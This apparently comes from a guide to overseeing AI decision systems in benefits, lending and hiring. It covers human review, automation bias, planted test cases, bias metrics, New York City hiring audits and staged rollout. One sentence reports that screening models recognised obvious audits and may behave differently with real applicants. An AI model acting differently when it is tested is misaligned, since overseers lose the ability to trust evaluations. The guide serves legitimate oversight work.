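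Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out to be right. An employer can provide both, for example by telling recruiters to override the system whenever it misses a required qualification shown on a CV, and by sending them monthly results from later rechecks of their decisions.

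### When a person makes the system less accurate

A reviewer can also replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

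People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). This gap was slightly larger in tasks that required choosing from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as most consequential decisions do. Adding explanations or showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

The outcome depended mostly on who was better to begin with. If people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same method and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

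| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who do barely better than guessing can't, so many of their overrides replace right answers with wrong ones.

These results varied a great deal between experiments. Most came from laboratory tasks, and all three studies used older or simulated AI systems. Current models are better at many tasks, so a reviewer who only repeats the system's work will probably reduce accuracy in more decisions. But the people judging hotel reviews had no information beyond the text the AI read. A caseworker who phones a claimant and learns that she was in hospital when the letter arrived has information the system lacks. Reviewers should spend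 their time on this kind of checking and leave checks of the system's arithmetic to automated tests.

### Which cases to review

An organisation that cannot give every case a proper review has to choose which cases get one. Suppose the benefits agency still has 24 reviewers for its 4,000 cases a day, and the system is wrong in 4% of them, or 160. Assume a reviewer notices 60% of errors when spending 10 minutes on each case, but only 10% when spending 2.5 minutes. Assume also that 60% of the system's errors are in the quarter of cases with its lowest confidence scores. These figures are invented, and an agency would have to measure its own.

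| Cases reviewed each day | Minutes per case | Wrong decisions among them | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 2.5 | 160 | 16 |
| 1,000 at random | 10 | 40 | 24 |
| The 1,000 least certain | 10 | 96 | 58 |
| The 900 least certain and 100 others at random | 10 | 92 | 55 |

In this example, reviewing every case quickly works worst. Reviewing the least certain cases corrects the most errors, but reviewers would never see the cases in which the system was confident and wrong. Robodebt's averaging rule, for instance, treated every result as equally certain. Replacing 100 of the uncertain cases each day with random ones reduces corrections by about three a day, but it lets reviewers see 2,000 of the other cases every 20 working days. They find about 27 errors there, enough to notice if confident errors become more common.

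This only works if the quarter of cases the system rates "least certain" really does contain more errors. The agency should check this on past cases before relying on the ratings. In a case study of lending, the Berlin research institute HIIG also considers human judgement most important in ambiguous cases. But there is little experimental evidence for dividing up work in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned some parts of a task to people and others to AI. On average, the combination did better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

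The severity of a decision matters as well as its uncertainty. The agency could review every refusal and every stopped payment, and let approvals go out automatically. If three in ten decisions are refusals, 24 reviewers would have 1,200 cases a day and 8.4 minutes for each, close to the original 10. Wrong approvals would get through, but they do less harm to claimants.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions can measure how well a system works, but it does not help people whose cases are not sampled. When a decision could leave someone without a home or medical care, sampling should supplement individual review.

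### Whether to show the recommendation first

A reviewer who sees a system's recommendation, such as "refuse, 87%", before opening the file may read the file looking for reasons to refuse. The tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking is called automation bias. To reduce it, the agency can hide the recommendation until the reviewer has entered a provisional decision, then show the recommendation and let the reviewer change the decision.

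*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think before accepting AI advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. Staff may therefore look for ways around them, such as entering "approve" every time just to see the recommendation.

Recording reviewers' answers before and after they see the system's recommendation also shows the agency how the recommendation affects their decisions. Suppose reviewers initially disagreed with the system in 200 cases last month, and a careful recheck finds that the system was right in 120 and the reviewers in 80. If they switched to the system's answer in 110 of the 120, the recommendation helped them. If they also switched in 70 of the 80, they were deferring to the system whether or not it was right, and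 they replaced 70 correct decisions with wrong ones.

Hiding the system's recommendation until the reviewer has made an initial decision takes more time, because the reviewer has to work through the case without it. It is also less useful when the system is much better than the reviewers at the task, since their initial decisions will often be wrong. An agency could hide the recommendation at first for all severe decisions and for a random tenth of the rest. If reviewers override the system far more often in these cases, they are probably not reading the other files closely enough.

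### What a low override rate means

Many organisations track how often reviewers override the system, but this rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are checking its decisions. A rate of 1% may mean that the system is right 99% of the time, or that reviewers are clicking "accept" without reading.

Developers who use AI agents face the same puzzle, because agents often have to ask permission before steps such as changing a file. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, or users may have stopped reading them. Anthropic's data also suggest that experienced users let the agent work without asking permission more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often. They seem to save their attention for when something looks wrong. This works for a programmer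 who can see and undo the agent's work, but it is less suited to decisions such as evictions, which a caseworker usually can't undo.

The agency can find out whether reviewers notice errors by planting test cases with known answers. Each is an invented claim with a wrong recommendation and enough evidence in the file to reveal the error, such as a medical report that contradicts the extracted data. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

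Suppose two teams each override 1% of recommendations, and each receives 50 planted errors over a few weeks:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate on real cases | 1% | 1% |
| Planted errors caught | 48 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Estimated share of real recommendations that are wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions that get through per 1,000 cases | Fewer than 1 | About 40 |

The estimate in the third row is the override rate divided by the share of planted errors caught. Team B caught a fifth of the planted errors, so its overrides represent about a fifth of the real ones. With only 50 test cases, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%, which puts the share of wrong recommendations between 3% and 10%. Even at the favorable end of these ranges, Team B has a serious problem that was not visible from its override rate. At 10 minutes per case, one reviewer would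 need a little over a working day to complete the 50 test cases.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers' overrides were correct and that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The agency can check the overrides by having experienced staff decide a sample of those cases again. It can make the planted errors realistic by copying mistakes found in past appeals and rechecks and changing the personal details. It should also plant some difficult cases in which the recommendation is right, so that a reviewer who overrides everything unusual does not get a perfect score. The system must remove every planted case before it sends letters or changes payments.

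Reviewers should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are. If a team does badly on them, the manager should first look at how much time it had and whether the evidence was easy to find. The manager can learn very little about an individual from two or three test cases. Reviewers who fear punishment may also start overriding the AI too often.

Some decisions have no agreed correct answer to test a reviewer against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. But people disagree about what a fair hiring decision is, and their views change, so it is hard to show that automation bias led a reviewer to the wrong outcome. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Test cases suit factual mistakes, such as a missed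 qualification or a misread income. For questions of judgement, the agency can have two reviewers decide the same case separately and discuss why they differ.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. The system may be poor, the rule may not fit local circumstances, or reviewers may be imposing their own preferences, as some did in the European experiment. The reviewers' written reasons help to show which explanation is right.

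### Whether required review protects flawed systems

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that promising a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems. Agencies and suppliers can then avoid responsibility when something goes wrong, because a person formally made the decision.

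Both experiments on biased advice support his view of what people can do. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the Joint Research Centre's results that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. If the former employees are right, the Cigna case illustrates his other objection. State rules required a doctor's review, and a doctor's name on the letter made a software result look like a medical opinion.

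There are still good reasons to keep human review. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together can do better than either alone when the people are good at the task. In van Terheyden's case, a doctor who read the record reached a different answer from the software. Reviewers also see problems that nobody thought to test for, and their overrides can be the first sign of a fault. If the agency removed the reviewers, nobody would notice a claimant's unusual illness before the payment stopped.

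Green wants an agency to show that it is appropriate to use an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. He thinks the public should be able to examine both before the agency adopts the system. He does not propose simply removing people. These requirements are much stricter than a rule that a person must be "in the loop", and they would delay some useful systems. But an agency can collect the evidence on oversight fairly easily by using test cases.

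An organisation can apply the same idea to its own release approvals by assuming that reviewers will catch only the share of errors they have been shown to catch. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and its reviewers catch a fifth of planted errors, approvers should expect about 4% of cases to be wrong after review. If they wouldn't release a system with that error rate and no reviewers, they shouldn't release this one either.

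## Testing for bias with the same criteria across teams

Because case reviewers don't reliably correct biased advice, an organisation also has to compare how its decisions turn out for different groups of people.

Many organisations don't test their AI models for bias. Earnest allegedly never tested its lending models for bias, and only 12 of the 23 Australian firms in ASIC's review had AI policies that mentioned fairness. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals using predictive models said they had tested them for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% said they had tested them for bias. When several teams in one organisation do test for bias, their results are often hard to compare or combine.

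### Three measures that can disagree

The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the rate of the group that fares best. If an employer interviews 50% of its male applicants and 40% of its female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.80. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection process puts a group at a disadvantage. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US workplace discrimination law, calls this guideline "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio slightly above or below 0.80 doesn't settle whether an employer discriminated.

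Unlike the impact ratio, a test for equal error rates takes into account whether the decisions were right. It checks, for example, whether a lender refuses the same share of reliable borrowers and approves the same share of future defaulters in each group. A calibrated credit score means the same thing for every group, so people with the same score repay equally often, whichever group they belong to.

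Suppose a lender compares two models on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and knows which applicants would repay. Both models give the same results for group A.

| | Group A, either model | Group B, first model | Group B, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Approved | 800 | 400 | 700 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 10% | 40% | 10% |
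| Defaulters approved | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The first model is calibrated, because its approvals and refusals mean the same thing in both groups. But it refuses reliable borrowers in group B four times as often as those in group A. The second model has equal error rates and an impact ratio above 0.80, but the borrowers it approves in group B default more than twice as often as those in group A. A team that checks only calibration would pass the first model and fail the second, while a team that checks error rates or the impact ratio would do the opposite.

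The conflict follows from arithmetic. In any group:

share of defaulters approved = share of reliable borrowers approved × (reliable borrowers ÷ defaulters) × (approved who default ÷ approved who repay)

With the first model, this gives 0.9 × 4 × 1/9 = 0.4 for group A and 0.6 × 1.5 × 1/9 = 0.1 for group B. The last factor is the same for both groups because the model is calibrated, but the middle factor differs because group A has 4 reliable borrowers per defaulter and group B has 1.5. At least one of the approval shares must therefore differ too.

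When groups have different base rates (here, the shares who would repay), calibration and equal error rates generally cannot both hold unless the model predicts perfectly. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this for yes-or-no predictions. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) note in *Fairness Under Composition* that Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result for scores. Different base rates also make equal approval rates conflict with equal error rates. The second model has the same error rates in both groups, but it approves 80% of group A and 70% of group B because a smaller share of group B would repay.

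An organisation therefore has to choose which measure matters most for each decision. The available data also limit the choice. To calculate error rates or calibration, a team has to know what the correct decision was for each person, and it rarely knows this for people it refused. The impact ratio is the crudest of the three measures, but it is the only one nearly every team can calculate, because it requires just the numbers of people who applied and who succeeded.

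### How every team can report a pass

Teams that all use the impact ratio can still reach different verdicts on the same data. Suppose an employer receives applications from 400 white, 100 Asian and 100 Black people, and interviews 200, 52 and 40 of them. Here are five ways to calculate the lowest impact ratio:

| Method | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Compare each group with the one that fares best | 0.77 |
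| Compare each group with white applicants | 0.80 |
| Combine Asian and Black applicants into one group | 0.92 |
| Add last year's data, when the employer interviewed 48% of Black applicants and the other rates were the same | 0.85 |
| Leave out people who did not state their race, if half of the rejected applicants in every group skipped the question | 0.84 |

A team could defend any of these methods, but only the first gives a result below 0.80. If four departments each chose one of the other methods, all four would report a pass.

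The situation in the last row can easily arise by accident. If the form asks about race only after the first sift, the people rejected in that sift never answer. Leaving them out raises every group's success rate and brings the rates closer together, so the process looks fairer than it is.

### Gaps that grow from stage to stage

When different teams run different stages of a process, each stage can pass its own bias test while the whole process fails. Suppose 8,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. At every stage, 50% of the remaining applicants from group A advance, compared with 45% from group B.

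| Stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Impact ratio of the stage | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV filter | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Online test | 2,000 | 1,620 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Interview | 1,000 | 729 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Each stage has a ratio of 0.90, above the 0.80 threshold, but the ratios multiply, so the whole process has a ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. To keep a three-stage process at 0.80, every stage would need a ratio of about 0.93. If each stage only just passed, at 0.80, the overall ratio would be about 0.51.

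A later stage can also offset bias in an earlier one. If the CV filter turns away good candidates from group B but the interview favours that group, the total may look fine, so the organisation needs the results for each stage as well as the total. The total should include the stages where people decide. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited a partly automated hiring process and followed applicants beyond the automated part, using five years of decisions at Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service. It also found that the supplier and the organisation using the system had different information about it.

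Systems can also interfere with each other when they compete for the same people. Dwork and Ilvento studied this mainly with a strict definition of fairness, which requires similar chances for people who are similar for the purpose of a decision. They proved that systems that each meet this definition may not meet it when combined.

Suppose a job centre can make each client only one offer a month, either a training course or a parenting programme, and the parenting programme takes priority. Two clients are equally suited to the training, and the training system would select each with a probability of 50%. One has young children, so the parenting system selects her with a probability of 60%. It never selects the other client. The parent receives a training offer only if the parenting system does not select her and the training system does, which has a probability of 40% × 50% = 20%. The other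 client still has a 50% chance. Each system treats people alike if they are similar in the ways relevant to its programme, but the parent has lost most of her chance of training. If most of the clients with young children are women, the centre will offer training to fewer women than men.

Dwork and Ilvento suggest choosing at random which system considers each person and then running only that one. With a fair coin toss, each client would have a 25% chance of training. This restores equality but lowers the chance for the client without children, which was 50% before.

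The theorem shows that fair systems can combine into an unfair whole, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Systems that look unfair separately can also combine into a fair whole. Testing each system separately therefore can't show whether the whole is fair.

### Gaps too small for one team to detect

A small team may see a gap and be unable to tell it from chance. The usual check is a z-test, which divides the gap between two selection rates by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

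z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the groups have equal chances of selection, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in 20, so analysts usually call a gap statistically significant when z is beyond those values.

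Suppose a team has 200 applicants from each group and selects 30% of group A and 24% of group B. The overall rate is 27%, so z = 0.06 ÷ 0.0444, or about 1.35. The gap is not statistically significant, and the impact ratio is exactly 0.80, so the team reports that it passed both tests.

If ten teams get this same result, they have 2,000 applicants from each group in total, and z rises to about 4.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 50,000 tries. Across the ten teams, 120 fewer people from group B than from the other group have been successful, but no team has reported a problem.

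A result that is not significant often means only that a team has too little data. With 200 applicants per group, the true gap could plausibly range from 3 points in group B's favour to 15 points against it. If the true rates are 30% and 24%, a team with this many applicants will get a significant result only about a quarter of the time.

#### When pooling misleads

Adding up raw counts across teams can create a gap between groups that no team has. Suppose one department selects half of the applicants from each group, and another selects a tenth. If 800 people from group A apply to the first department and 200 to the second, and group B does the reverse, 420 people from group A are selected and 180 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.43, though each department selects both groups at the same rate. The analyst should calculate the gap within each department first and then average the gaps,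 giving larger departments more weight. The raw totals are still useful because they may lead someone to ask why so few people from group B apply to the less selective department.

Pooling can also hide a gap, as it did in the pymetrics hiring records that Bommasani and colleagues analysed. Across all applications, the company's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported similar totals and found no cause for concern. But US guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant gap. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse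 impact.

The 10.6% figure is corrected for false alarms, which become common when analysts run hundreds of tests. Without that correction, it would be 17.6%. In the positions that showed adverse impact, about 40,800 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have been recommended if their recommendation rates had matched that of the best-faring group. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not say how many of those recommendations would have been right.

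The organisation needs results for each position, for each stage and for all positions and stages combined, because a gap can appear in one of these sets of results and not in the others.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City tried to make employers publish such tests through Local Law 144, which covers software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The audit has to report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

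Few employers have published bias audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) found 13 separate reports, according to Gerchick and colleagues, and *Applied and Filtered* reports that 5% of covered employers had posted one. But nobody outside the companies can be sure which employers the law covers, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool "substantially assists" its decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

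The 13 reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.80. The remaining 4% averages about one low ratio per report. Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% included at least one ratio below 0.80. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

The audits also show how much a result can depend on method. The law requires auditors to compare each group with the one that fares best, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that was. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and this often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Some audits used invented data, including scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats real people. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers.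 Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably contained some of the same results for tools from HireVue, so readers could not tell how any one of these companies treated its own applicants.

Missing data caused the most doubt. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these applicants could change each result. For example, suppose an employer selects 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the best-faring group's rate is 50%, so the ratio is 0.90. Another 20 applicants gave no information. If all 20 belonged to this group and the employer rejected them, the group's rate would be 45 out of 120 and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If the employer selected all 20, the ratio would rise to 1.08. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80. If the missing applicants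 had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% still could have been.

Enforcement caught little of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review. City officials had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Employers can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

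An organisation that wants its teams to test for bias can learn from these failures. If teams are allowed to decide whether a rule applies to them, which data to use and which people to leave out, most will report good results, and readers will not know what those results mean.

### Audits of language models that screen applicants

Researchers often test language models for bias by changing only the name on a CV. In the test by Gao and colleagues, only the pairs in which the white and Black candidates got different answers are evidence about racial bias. With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the white candidate got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate did in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. Later models either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. The 3.01-point gap came from a small model in Meta's Llama family, while a larger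 Llama model released four months later showed almost no gap.

Other audits disagree about whether there is a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups in advance, and none showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. They also found that the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, so models may behave differently with real applicants.

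More realistic tests can find larger gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that interview rates differed by up to 12% when tests included details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Simple instructions not to discriminate had worked in tests without these details but failed when they were added. Changing the model's internal representation of race and gender kept the gaps below 2.5%, but an employer that buys a model through an online service usually can't do this.

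The result also depends on what the model has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, varying the signs of gender and ethnicity but keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five fairly old models estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment for each version. In every test, the models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%. The job recommendations differed much less, with management jobs recommended only slightly more often for men. The written assessments described the female versions as warmer and less assertive.

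Part of this came from the test's design. The female versions contained words such as "understanding" and the male ones words such as "technical", and the written assessments largely repeated them. When both versions used the same descriptions, some models still gave men higher salaries based on the name, title and pronouns alone, while others did not. Even so, a team that tested only job recommendations would have reported much less bias in these models than a team that tested salaries.

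An organisation can therefore use published audits to learn what to look for, but they can't show that its own tool is fair. The organisation has to test its own model version, with its own instructions and realistic files, and assess the output that its staff use.

### When the output is free text

Relins and Birks argue that without an agreed standard for a correct text, both bias and accuracy are hard to measure. A team can count approvals by group and compare a risk score's error rates by ethnicity or age, but the unfairness in a written judgement may lie in its emphasis or in what it leaves out.

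In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a problem that an ordinary comparison of groups would miss. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of invented CVs in which only the applicant's name was changed. Three sentences of each summary stated facts, and a fourth assessed how well the person suited the job. The facts hardly changed with the name, but the assessment sometimes did. Two language models then scored the applicants from 1 to 10.

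When the judges read the original CVs, some groups scored slightly higher than others. When they read only the assessment sentence, these differences became negligible, but individual scores became less stable. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the highest and lowest scores among an applicant's eight versions differed by at least two points in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% when it read the CVs and 5.9% when it read the whole summary. This suggests that employers should be wary of short verdicts without the facts behind them. The name changed the result for individuals, but no group consistently lost, so comparing group averages would not have revealed the problem. No human recruiters took part, so the effect on real hiring remains unknown.

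A team can test AI-written text for bias by measuring how it affects decisions. The team creates two versions of a file that differ only in the name, has the model summarise both, and passes the summaries to the person or system that decides. It also puts the same file through this process twice, because a language model's output varies between runs. If the decision changes in 8% of pairs with different names and 7% of pairs with the same name, the name probably matters little, but if the figures are 8% and 2%, it matters a lot.

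Repeated runs with the same name can also help identify the cases that a new name would affect most. Nghiem and colleagues found that 72% to 88% of the cases whose assessments changed most with a new name were also unusually unstable when the name stayed the same. About a fifth of all cases were unstable in this way. An employer could identify these cases without knowing anyone's race or gender and have a person read the full CVs.

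### A shared minimum test

The invented city could require every team to run one basic test and let teams add others. It should fix the details before anyone sees the results:

| Detail | The city's rule |
|---|---|
| What to count | The share of people with a favourable outcome at each stage and in the whole process |
| Groups | One list of categories for sex, age, ethnicity and disability, plus combinations such as older women |
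| Comparison | Each group with the one that fares best, for each job or type of benefit |
| Period | The last calendar year, or the last three years for groups with fewer than 30 people |
| Missing data | The number of people without group data, and the highest and lowest ratios they could produce |
| Errors | The share of refusals that prove wrong when staff recheck a random sample from each group |
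| When to investigate | A ratio below 0.80 or a statistically significant gap |

The last rule uses "or" because the two signals detect different problems. The ten teams in the earlier example had a ratio of exactly 0.80, so a rule requiring both signals would have missed a gap that was almost certainly real. With very large numbers, the significance test will also detect tiny gaps. The investigation of a tiny gap can be brief, but someone should still record the reason for closing it.

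Teams should report one of three results: "gap found", "no gap found" or "too little data". A team with 200 applicants from each group and selection rates of 30% and 24% would have to report "too little data". It would report a pass if the only options were "pass" and "fail".

Every team then sends its counts to one person who is responsible for the combined result, for example the head of analysis in the central unit. She follows people from their first application to the final outcome, combines the gaps from different departments and adjusts for the number of tests. She also uses the inventory to group results by shared model. If ten small gaps all come from departments that use the same supplier's CV filter, the filter is probably the cause. She needs the authority to order an investigation and to ask for a system's suspension, since no single team would see a reason to act.

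The team starts an investigation by checking the counts. It then finds the stage where the gap arises and tests whether another threshold or rule would work as well with a smaller gap. If the online test causes most of the gap and predicts job performance no better than the CV filter, the city can drop the online test. Any change goes back through release approval, and the team repeats the bias test on the whole process.

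### Limits on collecting group data

The shared test needs information that an organisation may lack or be barred from collecting. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin, health and religion as special categories of data, which organisations may use only on specific legal grounds. US rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer that tests for bias by race and gender but is not allowed to ask who has children, so it misses unfair treatment of parents in one of those groups.

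Even where the law allows people to be asked their race, many don't answer or are never asked. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues therefore had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and they think this made them undercount the positions with adverse impact.

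US law is also changing. A 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind the four-fifths guideline, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote that its effect on employment policy was still unclear. States may take a different view. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported that California's regulators apply existing discrimination law in full to automated decisions. An employer that stops measuring gaps between groups could therefore still be liable for them.

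Organisations can reduce the privacy risk by asking for group data on a separate, voluntary form at the start of the process, explaining its purpose and storing it where neither caseworkers nor the decision system can read it. The owner of the combined result links the group data to outcomes by case number and publishes only totals. This protects people from misuse of their data by the staff who decide their cases, but the data could still leak, and some people will reasonably refuse to answer.

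Some analysts guess a person's group from a name or address instead. Wrong guesses make gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size, with true selection rates of 30% and 24%. If the analyst misclassifies a fifth of each group, the rates appear to be 28.8% and 25.2%, and the impact ratio appears to be 0.88 instead of the true 0.80. Guessing also creates sensitive data about people who never agreed to provide it, so the legal limits may still apply.

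Name-swap tests need no personal data, because the applicants are invented, but they detect only a system's reaction to names. Earnest's scorecard penalised applicants through the default rate at their college, which a name-swap test would not have detected.

### The case for local measures

Some teams will reasonably object that one test can't suit every decision. Sickle cell disease is much more common among Black people than among white people in the United States, so a hospital model that offered both groups the same number of follow-up appointments would fail its Black patients. The main test there is whether the model misses the same share of sick people in each group. For a lender setting interest rates, calibration may matter most, because a score that overstates one group's risk leads the lender to overcharge that group.

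Local staff also know which groups to examine. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites an audit of public employment services in which overall equality between men and women could hide gaps by age, salary level and combinations of groups. The review also warns that a test can predict performance well on average and still exclude a disabled person for reasons unrelated to the job. A timed typing exercise, for example, could exclude someone who would use dictation software at work. With only three such applicants a year, an impact ratio would not reveal the problem, but a recruiter could discover it by asking them.

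A single fixed target can also encourage manipulation. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor chooses whichever data or model gives the best-looking result. A team that only has to reach 0.80 might raise its ratio by approving a few borderline cases just before year-end, without correcting the rule that caused the gap.

These are good reasons to add local tests to the shared one, but not to replace it. If the hospital could choose to report only error rates, nobody could include its results in the combined analysis, and a team with a bad impact ratio could pick a measure that it passes. The hospital should therefore report the gap in appointments, explain that it reflects the difference in disease rates, and show that the model misses equal shares of sick patients. Each team should register its local tests before it runs them and send every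 result to the owner.

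## Expanding in stages, monitoring and correcting errors

Release tests, including bias tests, mostly use past cases, so a system that passes them can still fail with new applicants. In a staged expansion, the organisation lets the system decide a few cases at first and adds more only while the results meet written conditions.

### From a shadow run to full use

The invented city has approved its housing benefit system for the disability supplement, with a limit of 3,000 suspensions a year, or 250 a month. It could introduce the system like this:

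| Stage | What happens | Go on if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run, two months | The system scores every claim, but staff decide without seeing its answers | Staff recheck 300 proposed suspensions and find at most 3 wrong | More than 3 are wrong |
| Small trial, three months | The system decides 10% of claims, chosen at random, which means about 75 suspensions | At most 2 are wrong, and claimants who object get an answer within two days | 3 are wrong, or one wrong suspension costs someone their home care |
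| Wider use, six months | The system decides 50% of claims | At most 1% of suspensions are wrong, with no unexplained gap between groups | The system makes more errors than staff in the same month |
| Full use | The system decides 95% of claims, and staff decide the rest | | The same condition applies |

The shadow run is the best time to measure errors, because the system proposes 250 suspensions a month without harming anyone. In the small trial it makes only 25 a month, so the city would need a year to collect 300. But the city can learn only from real use whether the letters reach claimants who are in hospital, and whether caseworkers answer objections in time.

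A stopping condition should rarely be triggered by chance. If 1% of suspensions are wrong, there is a 4% chance that 75 suspensions will include three or more errors. If 5% are wrong, the chance is 73%. The trial would therefore usually detect a system with a 5% error rate, but the city can't rely on it to detect one with an error rate only slightly above 1%.

The city should write these numbers down before the shadow run, because a team that has worked on a system for a year will find reasons to excuse a poor result. It also has to keep the old process working, or it will have nothing to go back to. Leaving 5% of claims with staff keeps the staff in practice. If the city picks those claims at random, it can also compare the system with people handling the same kinds of cases in the same month.

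### How much a clean sample can prove

If staff check 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, or 10,000 wrong decisions in a million. This is because, at a 1% error rate, the chance of finding no errors in 300 decisions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, when a sample contains no errors, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked.

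| Cases checked | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate | People affected per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 26,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 1.4% | 14,000 |

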